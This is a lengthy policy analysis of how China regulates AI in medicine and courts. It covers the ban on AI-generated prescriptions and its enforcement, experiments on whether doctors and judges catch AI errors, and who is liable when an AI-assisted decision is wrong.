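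Rare diseases are a stronger example, because a village doctor may never have seen one. Zhang Shuyang, the president of Peking Union Medical College Hospital, told Yang that the average time to diagnose a rare disease in China had fallen from four years to four weeks. Zhang's hospital built one of the AI models that helped, but a national network of hospitals also contributed, so the improvement isn't due to the software alone.

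Whether automation bias harms patients depends on how accurate the doctor is without the software. Suppose a village doctor working alone misses 30 out of 100 serious cases, a city specialist misses 10, and the software misses 15. If both doctors accept every answer the software gives, the village doctor's misses fall from 30 to 15, while the specialist's rise from 10 to 15. A village doctor who conscientiously overrules the software whenever it looks wrong could easily miss more cases than one who never does.

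The best argument for using AI in clinics supports following its advice, but the reference-only rule assumes that the doctor can disagree with it. When the doctor cannot, the rule still determines who is responsible for the diagnosis but adds little protection for the patient.

The village doctor can still provide information the software lacks. The doctor can feel the woman's abdomen and see that she is sweating, and may have known her for 20 years as someone who never complains. Software that receives only "nausea, stomach pain" cannot use any of this. The doctor's most valuable contribution may be to make sure the software receives complete facts, which is more realistic than asking a village doctor to find the flaw in a specialist's reasoning.

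The argument assumes that the software will miss 15 cases in the clinic, as it did in the hospital where engineers tested it. Clinics have older equipment and different patients. Dong reports concern that AI may give wrong prompts when its training data are skewed or the disease is rare, and that the system of AI screening followed by a doctor's review needs strengthening. Under the imaging guidelines, researchers should test for such differences, but the 2025 opinions do not require a clinic's AI to pass a local test before it counts towards the target.

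When a test result can be sent as a file, a doctor at the county hospital can be the colleague the clinic lacks. The 2025 opinions support shared county centres for scans, ECGs and pathology, and the experts Dong interviewed favoured combining remote consultation with AI in the clinics. The clinic takes the scan, the software marks it, and a county radiologist makes the diagnosis. The radiologist must also read some of the scans the software passed as clear, to catch what it missed. This helps the woman with stomach pain only if someone in the village thinks to record an ECG. A rule that everyone over a certain age with such pain gets one might therefore protect her better than another layer of review.

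Money will affect how widely hospitals use AI-assisted diagnosis. They cannot charge patients separately for it, and some heads of primary institutions told Dong that the running costs put them off. Xinhua reports that Guangxi is exploring insurance payments and plans to send the best models from a national imaging contest to its clinics through a shared cloud platform. Yu Yongming, who runs a hospital in the region, thinks the plan will depend on whether primary-care doctors accept the software. His hospital intends to give them training and technical support along with the software.

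## The ban on prescriptions generated by AI

China's health authorities are stricter about AI in prescribing than in diagnosis. A doctor may start from an AI's suggested diagnosis, and a judge in Shenzhen may sign reasons that an LLM drafted. But the NHC forbids AI to automatically generate prescriptions for patients treated online, and it made no exception for prescriptions that a doctor approves afterwards.

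### What the 2022 rules require

The ban is in *互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）* (2022), the rules on online care that the NHC issued with the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine. Under Article 13, doctors must verify their identity before they see a patient, and neither another person nor AI software may impersonate or replace them. Article 21 requires the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription personally. It strictly forbids using "AI and the like" to generate prescriptions automatically, and forbids anyone to supply the drug before the prescription is written.

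The words "and the like" extend the ban beyond AI. Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Measures of Shanghai Municipality for the Administration of Internet Hospitals* (2024), the city's own rules, uses "artificial intelligence or other automated means" for the phrase in its English version. A platform therefore can't avoid the ban by arguing that its program is a simple template and not AI.

An earlier draft of the national rules required only that the doctor personally receive the patient. Gu, Li and You (2022), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, note in *解读《互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）》* that the NHC changed this to require that the doctor personally provide the service, which covers every stage from diagnosis to prescribing. They think Article 21 added no new duty, because older rules already required that a doctor write the prescription. They believe the NHC was responding to platforms that had let AI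 write prescriptions or had added prescriptions after the sale.

The NHC also bars medical staff from earning more when patients buy more drugs, to try to remove the motive for AI-generated prescriptions. Hospitals must keep chats and recordings of consultations for at least three years to preserve the evidence.

These rules apply only to online care. Gu and colleagues argue that AI can be no more than a reference when doctors see patients in person too, but Article 21's explicit ban on automatically generating prescriptions does not cover those consultations.

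### Choosing the drug first

A prescription normally follows a diagnosis, but some Chinese platforms reversed the order. Wu Yiwen, a health law specialist at Wuhan University, told *Legal Daily* in June 2026 that the customer first chose a drug, the platform then added a prescription, and someone reviewed it as a formality.

Suppose a man with a painful toe adds colchicine, a gout drug whose effective dose is close to a toxic one, to his basket in an app. The app asks him to pick a condition from a list and tick boxes confirming that he has taken the drug before and has no allergies. Software turns his answers into a consultation record ("gout, follow-up visit, no allergies") and fills in a prescription for the drug in the basket. The completed form goes to a doctor at a partner internet hospital, with an "approve" button, and then to a pharmacist, before a courier sets off to deliver the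 drug.

The doctor can compare the drug with the diagnosis and the dose with the label. Both will match, because the software started with the drug and chose a diagnosis and dose to fit it. But the form doesn't mention clarithromycin, an antibiotic the man started yesterday, which can raise colchicine in the blood to a dangerous level. The doctor could learn this only by opening a chat and asking him.

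Asking takes time, and the platform has good reason to discourage it. A doctor who spends 15 seconds on each form can approve 1,920 in an eight-hour day. At five minutes each, the total is 96, so the platform would need 20 doctors to approve the same number. But at 15 seconds per form, the doctor contributes little except a name, and replacing the doctor with software would hardly change the result.

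This is why the NHC needed more than a requirement that a doctor approve each prescription. Under the 2022 rules, the patient must also provide medical records showing a clear diagnosis, and the doctor must end the online visit if it turns out to be a first consultation. A doctor who follows these rules has at least seen some evidence beyond the boxes the patient ticked.

### From Beijing to Hainan

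Local authorities have repeated the ban many times, usually adding some machinery to enforce it.

| Date | Issuer | What it required besides banning AI prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 (draft) | Beijing's health commission | More than three years' clinical experience for online medical staff; a pharmacist's check before the patient receives the prescription |
| By December 2024 | Shanghai | The doctor's electronic signature; three years' independent practice |
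| February 2025 | Hunan's health insurance authority | A link to the insurance system's prescription centre; two pharmacist reviews |
| June 2026 | Jiangxi's drug, health and insurance authorities | No pharmacy may use an internet hospital that lets AI prescribe; shared data and joint penalties |
| July 2026 | Hainan's drug regulator | No partnerships with internet hospitals that have a record of prescribing violations; a blacklist for repeat offenders |

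Cao reports in *Beijing to limit use of generative AI in online healthcare activities* that Beijing's draft had 41 articles. The public could comment on it until 16 September, according to Zhang's *Beijing to Toughen Rules on Online Diagnosis and Treatment, Ban AI-Generated Prescriptions* (2023). The prohibition appears to have survived the consultation, since Global Times' *Banning AI from prescribing medicines aims to safeguard people's health* (2025) lists Beijing, Shanghai and Fujian among the places that had issued bans before Hunan.

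Hunan's notice nevertheless attracted far more attention, probably because hospitals were rushing to install DeepSeek that month. The ban had already applied nationwide for three years, and Hunan's officials were telling internet hospitals to obey it, but RFA's *Officials in China's Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* presented it as a reaction to the rush. RFA also dated the notice 25 February, but *Hunan bars use of AI to prescribe medicines* (Zou, 2025), published that day, already called it recent.

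The new part was the procedure for issuing and checking prescriptions. Zou reports that internet hospitals had to connect to the insurance authority's electronic prescription centre and that doctors had to consult properly with patients or their families. A pharmacist at the medical institution then checks the prescription, and another at the retail pharmacy checks it again.

The insurance authority issued the notice as part of its rules for pharmacies that can bill the public insurance fund. A false prescription can lead to a false claim on the fund. Someone might obtain a reimbursed drug they don't need and resell it, or a pharmacy might bill for a drug and hand over something else. The prescription centre gives the authority a record to compare with the bills.

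*向“虚假问诊”“AI代开方”亮剑* (Shu, 2026) describes how three agencies divide enforcement under Jiangxi's notice. Market regulators punish pharmacies that sell drugs without a valid prescription, and health officials punish doctors who prescribe without seeing the patient. Insurance officials work with market regulators on fraud against the insurance fund. All three agencies act together against AI-generated prescriptions and fake consultations.

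Hainan's provincial drug regulator banned automatic AI prescribing, fake consultations and prescriptions added after a sale, with penalties ranging from administrative fines to referral for prosecution. Li Mengyao (2026) reported the measure on Xinhua's site in *海南全面规范处方药零售管理*, and the government of Lingshui, a county in the province, published the same text.

### The pharmacist's check

On 25 May 2026 the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), China's drug regulator, issued guidelines for online sellers that allow only licensed pharmacists to review prescriptions. A ban on AI-written prescriptions would achieve less if AI could also approve them. The guidelines also require platforms to use technology to find and block AI-generated prescriptions. They are not formal law, but Sixth Tone's *China Tightens Online Pharmacy Rules on AI Use and Prescriptions* (2026) reports that industry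 officials expect them to make violations easier to prove.

The NMPA had proposed a limit of 300 prescriptions per reviewer per day, or about 96 seconds each in an eight-hour shift. The final version requires only a "reasonable range", according to the AI-written digest of Caixin's *China Tightens Rules on Online Prescription Drug Sales* (2026). This weakens the rule, because a limit is harder for inspectors to enforce when companies can dispute what is reasonable.

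The NMPA also kept a useful rule that bars sellers from showing a drug's uses or dosage until a pharmacist has approved the prescription. This would make it harder for the man with the sore toe to shop for colchicine by symptom and then work out which condition to claim.

### Three uses of AI

The NHC did not define "automatically generate", so it helps to test the words on particular cases.

In the first case, AI fills in the whole form for the man with gout and the doctor clicks "approve". This clearly breaks the rule, because the doctor must write the prescription personally and clicking "approve" does not change the fact that AI generated it. Jiang Yang, a lawyer, took the same view of the pharmacist's review, telling *Legal Daily* that AI screening followed by a pharmacist's check done as a formality still counts as illegal review by AI. A doctor may presumably choose the drug, dose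 and duration and let software add the patient's name and age.

The second case, in which the doctor has chosen colchicine and AI suggests the dose, is harder. A suggestion is not a prescription, and doctors have long looked up doses. But if the system also proposes the drug, frequency and duration, and the doctor accepts each one, the completed form is the same as in the first case. The rule doesn't specify when help becomes generation. A sensible test might be whether the doctor had to enter the choice or left the software's choice in place.

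A dispute in Xuzhou, in Jiangsu province, showed how little guidance doctors have. On 25 October 2026 a man surnamed Han took his grandmother to a hospital for high blood pressure. She was allergic to one class of blood-pressure drugs and had high uric acid. Han filmed the doctor consulting Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, on a phone. In *网友称医生用豆包开药，医院回应* (Bai, 2026), Han says that Doubao's answer supported using a drug and that the doctor was about to prescribe it when Han refused. The hospital says the doctor looked up a new drug, found it unsuitable and prescribed nothing.

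On either account, the doctor was consulting AI rather than letting it issue a prescription. The visit was also in person, so the 2022 rules do not cover it. Xiang (2026), in *医生查豆包不必谈之色变，但需补上规则*, compares the search to opening a drug handbook, but thinks Han's suspicion was reasonable. Hospitals should specify which tools doctors may use, what they must verify, and whether they should tell the patient. Unlike a handbook, a general chatbot can invent an answer when it lacks the information.

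The rules clearly allow the third case, in which the doctor writes the prescription and AI checks it for drug interactions. The NHC's 2018 standard for reviewing prescriptions, *医疗机构处方审核规范*, lets software assist pharmacists, who must check by hand anything the software flags or cannot assess. In June 2026 the NHC encouraged community clinics to explore AI pre-review, according to gmt8press' *Explore the promotion and application of medical artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostics* (2026).

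Here AI could save the man with gout, if someone has entered his antibiotic. It is also fast. Ju and colleagues (2025), in *AI工具辅助医保双通道外配处方点评的效果评价*, had four chatbots check 138 insurance prescriptions from a hospital. Kimi averaged 20 seconds, Doubao 36 and Tencent's Yuanbao 90, all significantly faster than people. Yuanbao's average is about the time a pharmacist would have had for each prescription under the abandoned limit of 300 a day.

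### Enforcement

The clearest reported punishment was for impersonating doctors and did not involve AI. In 2025, non-doctors on the staff of an internet hospital in Changsha County, Hunan, logged in to doctors' accounts and issued electronic prescriptions. After a tip-off, officials ordered the hospital to stop and fined it. *安全优先，网售处方药要守好“处方关”* (Zhang Chunxiang, 2026) does not give the amount of the fine. Article 13 treats a clerk and a program using a doctor's account alike, but inspectors may catch a clerk more easily because they can question one.

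Because an AI-generated prescription looks like any other, inspectors would have to look for traces such as a doctor's account that approves forms every 15 seconds, or hundreds of consultations with identical wording. The 2022 rules encourage provinces to use AI for this kind of analysis. Shanghai's drug regulator already runs six software robots that continuously scan the main sales platforms, partly because it has few inspectors for so many sellers (Zhuang et al., 2026, *药品网络销售数字化监测模式设计与应用场景*).

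CCTV reported that online drug sales exceeded 80 billion yuan in 2025, up from more than 70 billion in 2024, and that some shops reviewed prescriptions too fast or let AI review them. Within days of the NMPA publishing its guidelines, Caixin searched several platforms and found that some still displayed what prescription drugs were for and made only limited checks on customers' reported conditions. Because the search came so soon, it is better evidence of how platforms operated before the guidelines than of the guidelines' effect.

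Platforms can also sell medicines through AI without a prescription. Shanghai Observer's *AI问诊荐药再到一键下单* (2026) describes a man surnamed Chen who told a shopping app's AI in August that the tip of his tongue was red and sore. Within seconds it recommended a mouth spray and gave him a link to buy it. The spray contained alcohol, which was unsuitable for his damaged skin, and it hurt badly for several minutes. The only warning was in small print, "AI generated, for reference only". The platform gave him a 200-yuan voucher.

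The spray was apparently sold over the counter, so the ban on AI prescriptions did not protect him. In this setting, the customer is the only person who reviews the AI's "reference-only" answer. Customers know less about medicine than a doctor does, and the answer appears with a "buy" button under it.

### Repeat prescriptions

The best objection to the ban is that it requires doctors to write routine renewals for patients whose treatment rarely changes. If a woman has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for six years, software could confirm that her readings are stable and renew the prescription overnight. Requiring a doctor to write it again takes up time for both of them, and a doctor with hundreds of such requests may pay less attention to a patient whose condition has changed.

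One reply is that doctors can prescribe a longer supply. Hunan's first list of conditions eligible for long-term prescriptions covers 98 chronic diseases, including high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. A patient who gets 12 weeks' supply at a time instead of four needs four or five prescriptions a year rather than 13. Software can still collect the patient's readings, send reminders to renew and warn the doctor about a new drug.

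The other reply is that a repeat prescription is routine only if nothing has changed, and someone has to check. Han's grandmother also had high blood pressure, but her allergy and high uric acid made her a poor candidate for automatic renewal. Software could check for such things, perhaps more reliably than a tired doctor, but the 2022 rules would still bar it from writing the prescription, however well it performed.

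Longer prescriptions answer most of the objection, but many doctors would also like a button that copies the last prescription into a new form. This is not much like letting AI choose a drug, because the doctor wrote the original, but the button would still produce the new prescription automatically. The NHC has not said whether a doctor who rereads and signs the copy has written it personally.

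## Does a person's review catch AI errors? The experiments

The reference-only rule protects patients and litigants from an AI error only if the doctor or judge notices the error. Researchers have tested this mainly on doctors, because a study can put a wrong diagnosis into a test case and count how many doctors accept it. There is much less evidence about judges, partly because lawyers often disagree about which judgment is right.

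### Errors accepted and errors added

A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. In an invented example, an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors leave 10, and reviewers who catch 30% leave 35. If either group also wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 correct outputs, it adds 19 errors.

| Per 1,000 cases | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 30% |
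|---|---|---|
| AI errors that get through | 10 | 35 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overturned | 19 | 19 |
| Wrong results after review | 29 | 54 |

The weaker reviewers end up with 54 wrong results, more than the 50 they would have had by accepting every AI result. AI may still be worth using, because if the same people would get 120 cases wrong without it, 54 is a large improvement. A study that only compares doctors with and without AI can therefore find a large benefit even when the doctors' review makes the AI's results worse.

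### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could look at suggestions from ChatGPT-4o if they wanted to. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half the doctors received the model's suggestions unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

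According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the doctors who received unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. After statistical adjustment, the gap in correct top diagnoses was about 18 percentage points.

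These averages include the three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the errors had no effect on those cases, the fall in the other three was about 37 points. Consulting the AI was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors did so.

The trial was small and had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The planted errors were also far more common than a hospital would tolerate, which could have made the doctors suspicious. If so, they might catch even fewer errors in ordinary work, where most of the advice is right.

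Not every error that a doctor and an AI share should be blamed on automation bias, because some doctors would have made the same mistake without the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis about 56% of the time. Doctors who could not see it did so about 39% of the time, presumably because the symptoms misled them too. The difference was not statistically significant, and one author was affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

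Experience seems to help doctors catch AI errors, though not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the rating they were shown was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

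*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that false alarms about brain aneurysms had a similar effect on inexperienced readers. They rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the software wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in both cases. Both results support the concern about review by village doctors.

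### What radiologists gained and lost with DeepSeek

Chinese researchers have measured both the errors that AI corrects and those it adds. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked six radiologists to make diagnoses from 500 brain MRI reports. The radiologists first worked alone, then six weeks later read the same reports with suggested diagnoses and reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The share of reports they diagnosed completely correctly rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, and the average reading time fell from 61 to 53 seconds.

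With AI, the final diagnosis changed in 128 of the 500 cases, from wrong to right in 104 and from right to wrong in 24. The radiologists therefore corrected about 91% of the cases they had got wrong alone, and got wrong about 6% of those they had got right. The overall gain was large, but had these readings been part of actual care, 24 patients would have been worse off with AI.

Wang and colleagues suspect that junior radiologists relied too much on DeepSeek when diagnosing subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The model sometimes mistook it for another kind of bleed, and it was the only condition in which AI did not improve accuracy. The reference-only rule depends on doctors catching such errors, but the researchers did not report how many of the model's wrong suggestions the radiologists caught. Some of the 24 changes may have had nothing to do with AI, since a doctor may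 give different answers when reading the same report twice.

The task was also easier to review than ordinary radiology. The radiologists worked from another doctor's written findings instead of the images, so they did not have to find anything on a scan. Wang and colleagues also left out patients whose diagnosis remained uncertain, for whom a doctor might most want a second opinion.

### When accepting everything would have been better

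A South Korean experiment produced figures similar to those in the invented example. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had three professors and ten trainee doctors diagnose 100 images of the ear. Three months later, the same doctors diagnosed the images again, this time with the software's answer beside each one.

For the main diagnosis, the doctors' accuracy figures imply 467 wrong answers out of 1,300 when they worked alone and 129 with AI. With AI, they corrected 384 of their earlier mistakes and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. The software alone was wrong on 5 of the 100 images, equivalent to 65 errors out of 1,300, so the doctors would have made about half as many errors with AI if they had accepted all its answers.

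The doctors had a minute for each image but typically spent three seconds, with or without AI. Looking longer might have helped. The comparison also favoured the software, because Yi and colleagues counted an answer as right if two specialists agreed on it, and had trained the software on images labelled the same way. They dropped images on which the specialists disagreed.

Clinicians reject good advice in ordinary care too. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an evaluation in 16 Kenyan clinics, reports that clinicians ignored many useful recommendations. In a parallel study, they said they had lost confidence in the tool after it gave poor answers. A warning to distrust AI may therefore reduce errors from following bad advice but increase errors from rejecting good advice.

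### Loss of skill

Reviewers may catch fewer errors after years of working with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspected growths. It compared colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before and 22.4% after.

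That is a large fall in a short time among experienced doctors. But the researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of it. They also did not test whether the doctors became worse at noticing the software's mistakes. If the skill did fade, a hospital could not assume that its doctors would review AI as well five years after installing it as they did on the first day.

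### Pakistan's trial of JudgeGPT

The main trial of AI in courts measured how judges used it and how many cases they closed, but not whether they noticed its errors. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half the country's total, to three groups. The chatbot in the trial, JudgeGPT, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches Pakistani laws and judgments before answering and links its citations to their sources.

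| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work, including checking its output |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Law and technology in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Law and technology in general |

Districts with more judges from the first round of tailored training closed more cases. In a district with a typical share of such judges, the estimated increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. The number of appeals per 1,000 closed cases did not rise. These figures compare districts rather than individual judges and cover only about nine months after the training.

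The researchers also had GPT compare the same judge's judgments from before and after the course. It picked the later judgment in about 59% of comparisons for judges with tailored training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample, and their combined verdict matched GPT's about 71% of the time. But GPT may be biased towards writing that a similar model helped to produce.

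None of these measures would reliably detect an AI error that a judge had accepted. The researchers planted no errors and did not report how many false citations or missing facts reached the final judgments. Litigants might not appeal over a mistake they can't see. Pakistan's higher courts can also take years to reverse a ruling, so the researchers could not yet count reversals.

The chat logs are more informative about the reference-only rule. In nearly 60% of requests, the judges wanted information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In the remaining fifth, judges asked JudgeGPT to do more of the judging, for example by assessing what the right decision was or writing an order with little input from them. Some of Pakistan's judges were therefore willing to ask a chatbot what to decide, even though they kept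 full authority over their cases.

Tailored training encouraged judges to use AI to summarise documents and improve their own text, rather than to answer open-ended legal questions, where it is more likely to hallucinate. That seems sensible, though a summary can still omit an important fact, like the repayment in the earlier loan example.

### Errors that a judge can't see in one case

Experiments with Chinese judges have tested the influence of past judgments, but not of flawed AI output. In one experiment, judges used a precedent without citing it in their written opinions. If similar-case search influences judges in the same way, their judgments may show no sign of it.

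Research on the models themselves gives a better idea of what a judge would have to catch. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Tsinghua University, tested 16 LLMs on 177,100 versions of the facts from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. The researchers created these versions by changing details that should make no legal difference, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online.

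Hu and colleagues measured how often a model's answer changed when the detail changed, whether sentences moved consistently in one direction, and whether the model predicted real sentences more accurately for some groups than for others. They found all three problems across the models. Bias was stronger for personal characteristics than for other details, and larger or newer models were not significantly fairer. Models that predicted real sentences more accurately tended to be more biased, perhaps because they also reproduced the disparities in those sentences.

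Suppose a model recommends 14 months for a man and 12 for a woman in otherwise identical theft cases. The judge in the man's case sees only the 14 months, which is an ordinary sentence for the offence. Reading the file more carefully would not reveal the bias, because the file does not include the model's recommendation for a woman. A court could find the bias by running male and female versions of the same case through the model before judges start using it. The study tested models on their own, so it does not show how many biased suggestions judges would adopt.

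Judges may also add bias when they choose which advice to follow. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, where software scored offenders' risk of reoffending and recommended alternatives to jail for those at low risk. Judges who used the software imposed markedly less jail time, but they still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

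It can even be unclear whether a judge who overrules AI has caught an error. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated with LLMs a judicial experiment that earlier researchers had run with judges and law students. The models performed competently and, like the students, applied the law more formally than the judges did. The judges were less likely to follow precedent and more likely to be influenced by a sympathetic defendant. A judge who softens a model's strict draft may be correcting an injustice or making an exception that the law does not allow.

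### Does human review make flawed tools acceptable?

Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms in government, argues that requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight they require. The requirement then creates false security. An agency can adopt a tool too unreliable to use alone by promising that a person will check it. When the check fails, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

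Green would instead require the agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the tool suits the decision and that its proposed form of human review works in tests. The public would then be able to examine and approve the plan. The SPC's 2022 Opinions, by contrast, approved AI assistance with rulings without requiring any test of whether judges could catch the AI's mistakes.

The main reply is that people and AI can do better together than either does alone. In Wang and colleagues' study, radiologists scored 90.6% with DeepSeek and 74.6% without it, while DeepSeek alone scored 87.1%. However, DeepSeek's own score came from a different, much larger set of reports, so the radiologists' 3.5-point advantage over DeepSeek alone may not be real.

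Doctors can also be good at spotting AI errors in cases the software handles poorly. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on X-rays of children with a rare disease that makes bones brittle. In 86 instances, at least five radiologists disagreed with the software, and they were right in 76. Specialists can therefore have good reasons to overrule software, though this count leaves out any AI errors that most of the radiologists accepted.

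Other results support Green. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 American doctors, in which those who could use an LLM scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who could use it gained little because they often failed to use its correct answers.

The studies where review worked well show that people can oversee AI for at least some tasks, contrary to Green's claim. But his demand for testing still stands, because nobody could have known without a test that the fracture specialists would improve on their software and the Korean doctors would not.

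### Better ways to organise the review

Deciding before seeing the AI's output should help a reviewer keep an independent view. Wu and Lin observed that Chinese prosecutors found it hard to depart from a number on the screen, which is one reason to think so. But the trials described here did not compare reviewers who decided first with those who saw the AI's output first, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Shenzhen's courts have judges decide first when they use AI for drafting, although this may entrench a judge's first mistake.

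In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a further review settles disagreements. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* summarises a trial in which Dembrower and colleagues replaced one of the two radiologists with AI. The programme found about as many cancers as before, but 38% more cases needed a further review. Independent opinions produce more disagreements, so a hospital needs staff with time to resolve them.

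Warnings about particular answers also look promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them on 72 doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the Pakistani trial that used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six cases again contained planted errors. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each answer, they also saw a traffic light and an accuracy rating, based on ratings by three other LLMs. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the answers.

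The doctors received both kinds of cue together, so the trial can't separate their effects. A green light on a wrong answer could also make a doctor less careful. Still, a cue that points doctors to doubtful cases seems more useful than a label such as "for reference only", which appears on good and bad advice alike.

General training is probably not enough for people to catch AI errors, since the Pakistani doctors were still vulnerable to them after the 20-hour course. Tailored training changed what judges used JudgeGPT for, but that doesn't show it helped them catch its errors.

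Hospitals should also review the treatment separately from the diagnosis, because checking only the diagnosis can miss cases where a wrong AI estimate changed the treatment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee doctors classified breast images that came with AI estimates. When the estimate was wrong but the trainee classified the image correctly, the trainee still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases.

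### How far the results apply to China

Chinese doctors probably tend to accept wrong advice too, since this tendency appeared in several countries and Wang and colleagues saw signs of it in China. How often they accept it is much less likely to match the rates in these experiments, because the rates depend on the doctor's skill, the time available, the model and how often it is wrong. Wang and colleagues used reports from large hospitals, so their results are a poor guide to village clinics.

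Many primary-care doctors in China already use LLMs. *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* cites a survey of general practitioners in Zhejiang province in which 64.3% said they actively used DeepSeek. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, practitioners changed 62% of the medication suggestions from LLMs. The paper attributes this to a preference for individual prescriptions, but the high rate of changes does not show that they improved treatment.

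The JudgeGPT results are harder to apply to Chinese courts. The Pakistani judges had volunteered and were free to ignore the chatbot, whereas a Chinese judge may have to justify to a court leader a ruling that departs from the software's prediction. The Pakistani judges also decided an average of 115 cases a month, nearly twice as many as Shenzhen's judges handled per month in 2025.

Chinese courts could get a more relevant answer fairly cheaply. The SPC could give 200 judges from its pilot courts the same practice loan file, with an AI summary that omits a repayment of 20,000 yuan. Half would decide from the summary, and half would have to open the bank records first. The SPC could count how many judges in each group found the repayment and compare how long the groups took.

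## Who is liable when an AI-assisted judgment or diagnosis is wrong

When a judge overlooks a repayment in a real case rather than a practice file, the borrower loses 20,000 yuan. A similar mistake by a radiologist can kill a patient. The reference-only rule makes the judge or doctor responsible for the decision, but it doesn't determine who corrects the mistake, who pays for the harm, or whether anyone is punished. Under Chinese law, the answers are very different for courts and hospitals.

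### A judgment for 200,000 yuan

In the earlier loan example, suppose the debt was 200,000 yuan and the record of the 20,000-yuan bank transfer is on page 212 of a 300-page file. The court's LLM drafts reasons stating that the borrower has repaid nothing, and the judge signs a judgment for the full amount.

The borrower can appeal to the next court up within 15 days of receiving the judgment. With 20,000 yuan in dispute, the court fee for the appeal is about 300 yuan. The appeal court can re-examine the facts and reduce the debt to 180,000 yuan. The borrower doesn't have to prove that AI caused the mistake, because the bank record is enough.

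If the borrower misses the deadline, the judgment takes effect. The borrower can still apply for a retrial, usually to the court above and within six months, on the ground that the evidence did not support a basic fact. If the lender has already collected the money, the court orders the lender to return the extra 20,000, and neither the court nor its software supplier pays anything.

The borrower may have lost more than that, for example by selling a delivery van cheaply to pay the judgment. The State Compensation Law offers little help, because in civil cases it covers unlawful coercive measures, unlawful freezing of property and mistakes in enforcing a judgment, but not a mistake in the judgment itself.

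Criminal defendants have better protection, but mainly if they are innocent. Someone who serves a sentence and is then acquitted on retrial can claim compensation. In the earlier theft example, a defendant who served 33 months instead of 20 because everyone overlooked a repayment would still be guilty, and would generally get nothing for the extra 13 months. Even when the state pays, it can recover the money from a judge only for serious misconduct, such as corruption or deliberately bending the law, so a judge who trusted a faulty summary would owe nothing.

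### Lifelong responsibility and gross negligence

Under Article 25 of the SPC's 2015 opinions on judicial responsibility, judges are responsible for life for the quality of their cases. But the article limits penalties to judges who intentionally break the law or whose gross negligence leads to a wrong ruling with serious consequences.

The two rules are compatible because the first removes the time limit on discipline and the second sets the threshold for it. Ding Lianghua (2024), a law professor at Central South University, explains in *法官责任的层次及展开* that "lifelong" means a court can still pursue a judge who has moved, resigned or retired. Criminal prosecution still has its ordinary time limits, and the crimes of bending the law require intent. A judge who signs the loan judgment in 2026 could face discipline for it in 2046, but only if the mistake meets the second rule's threshold.

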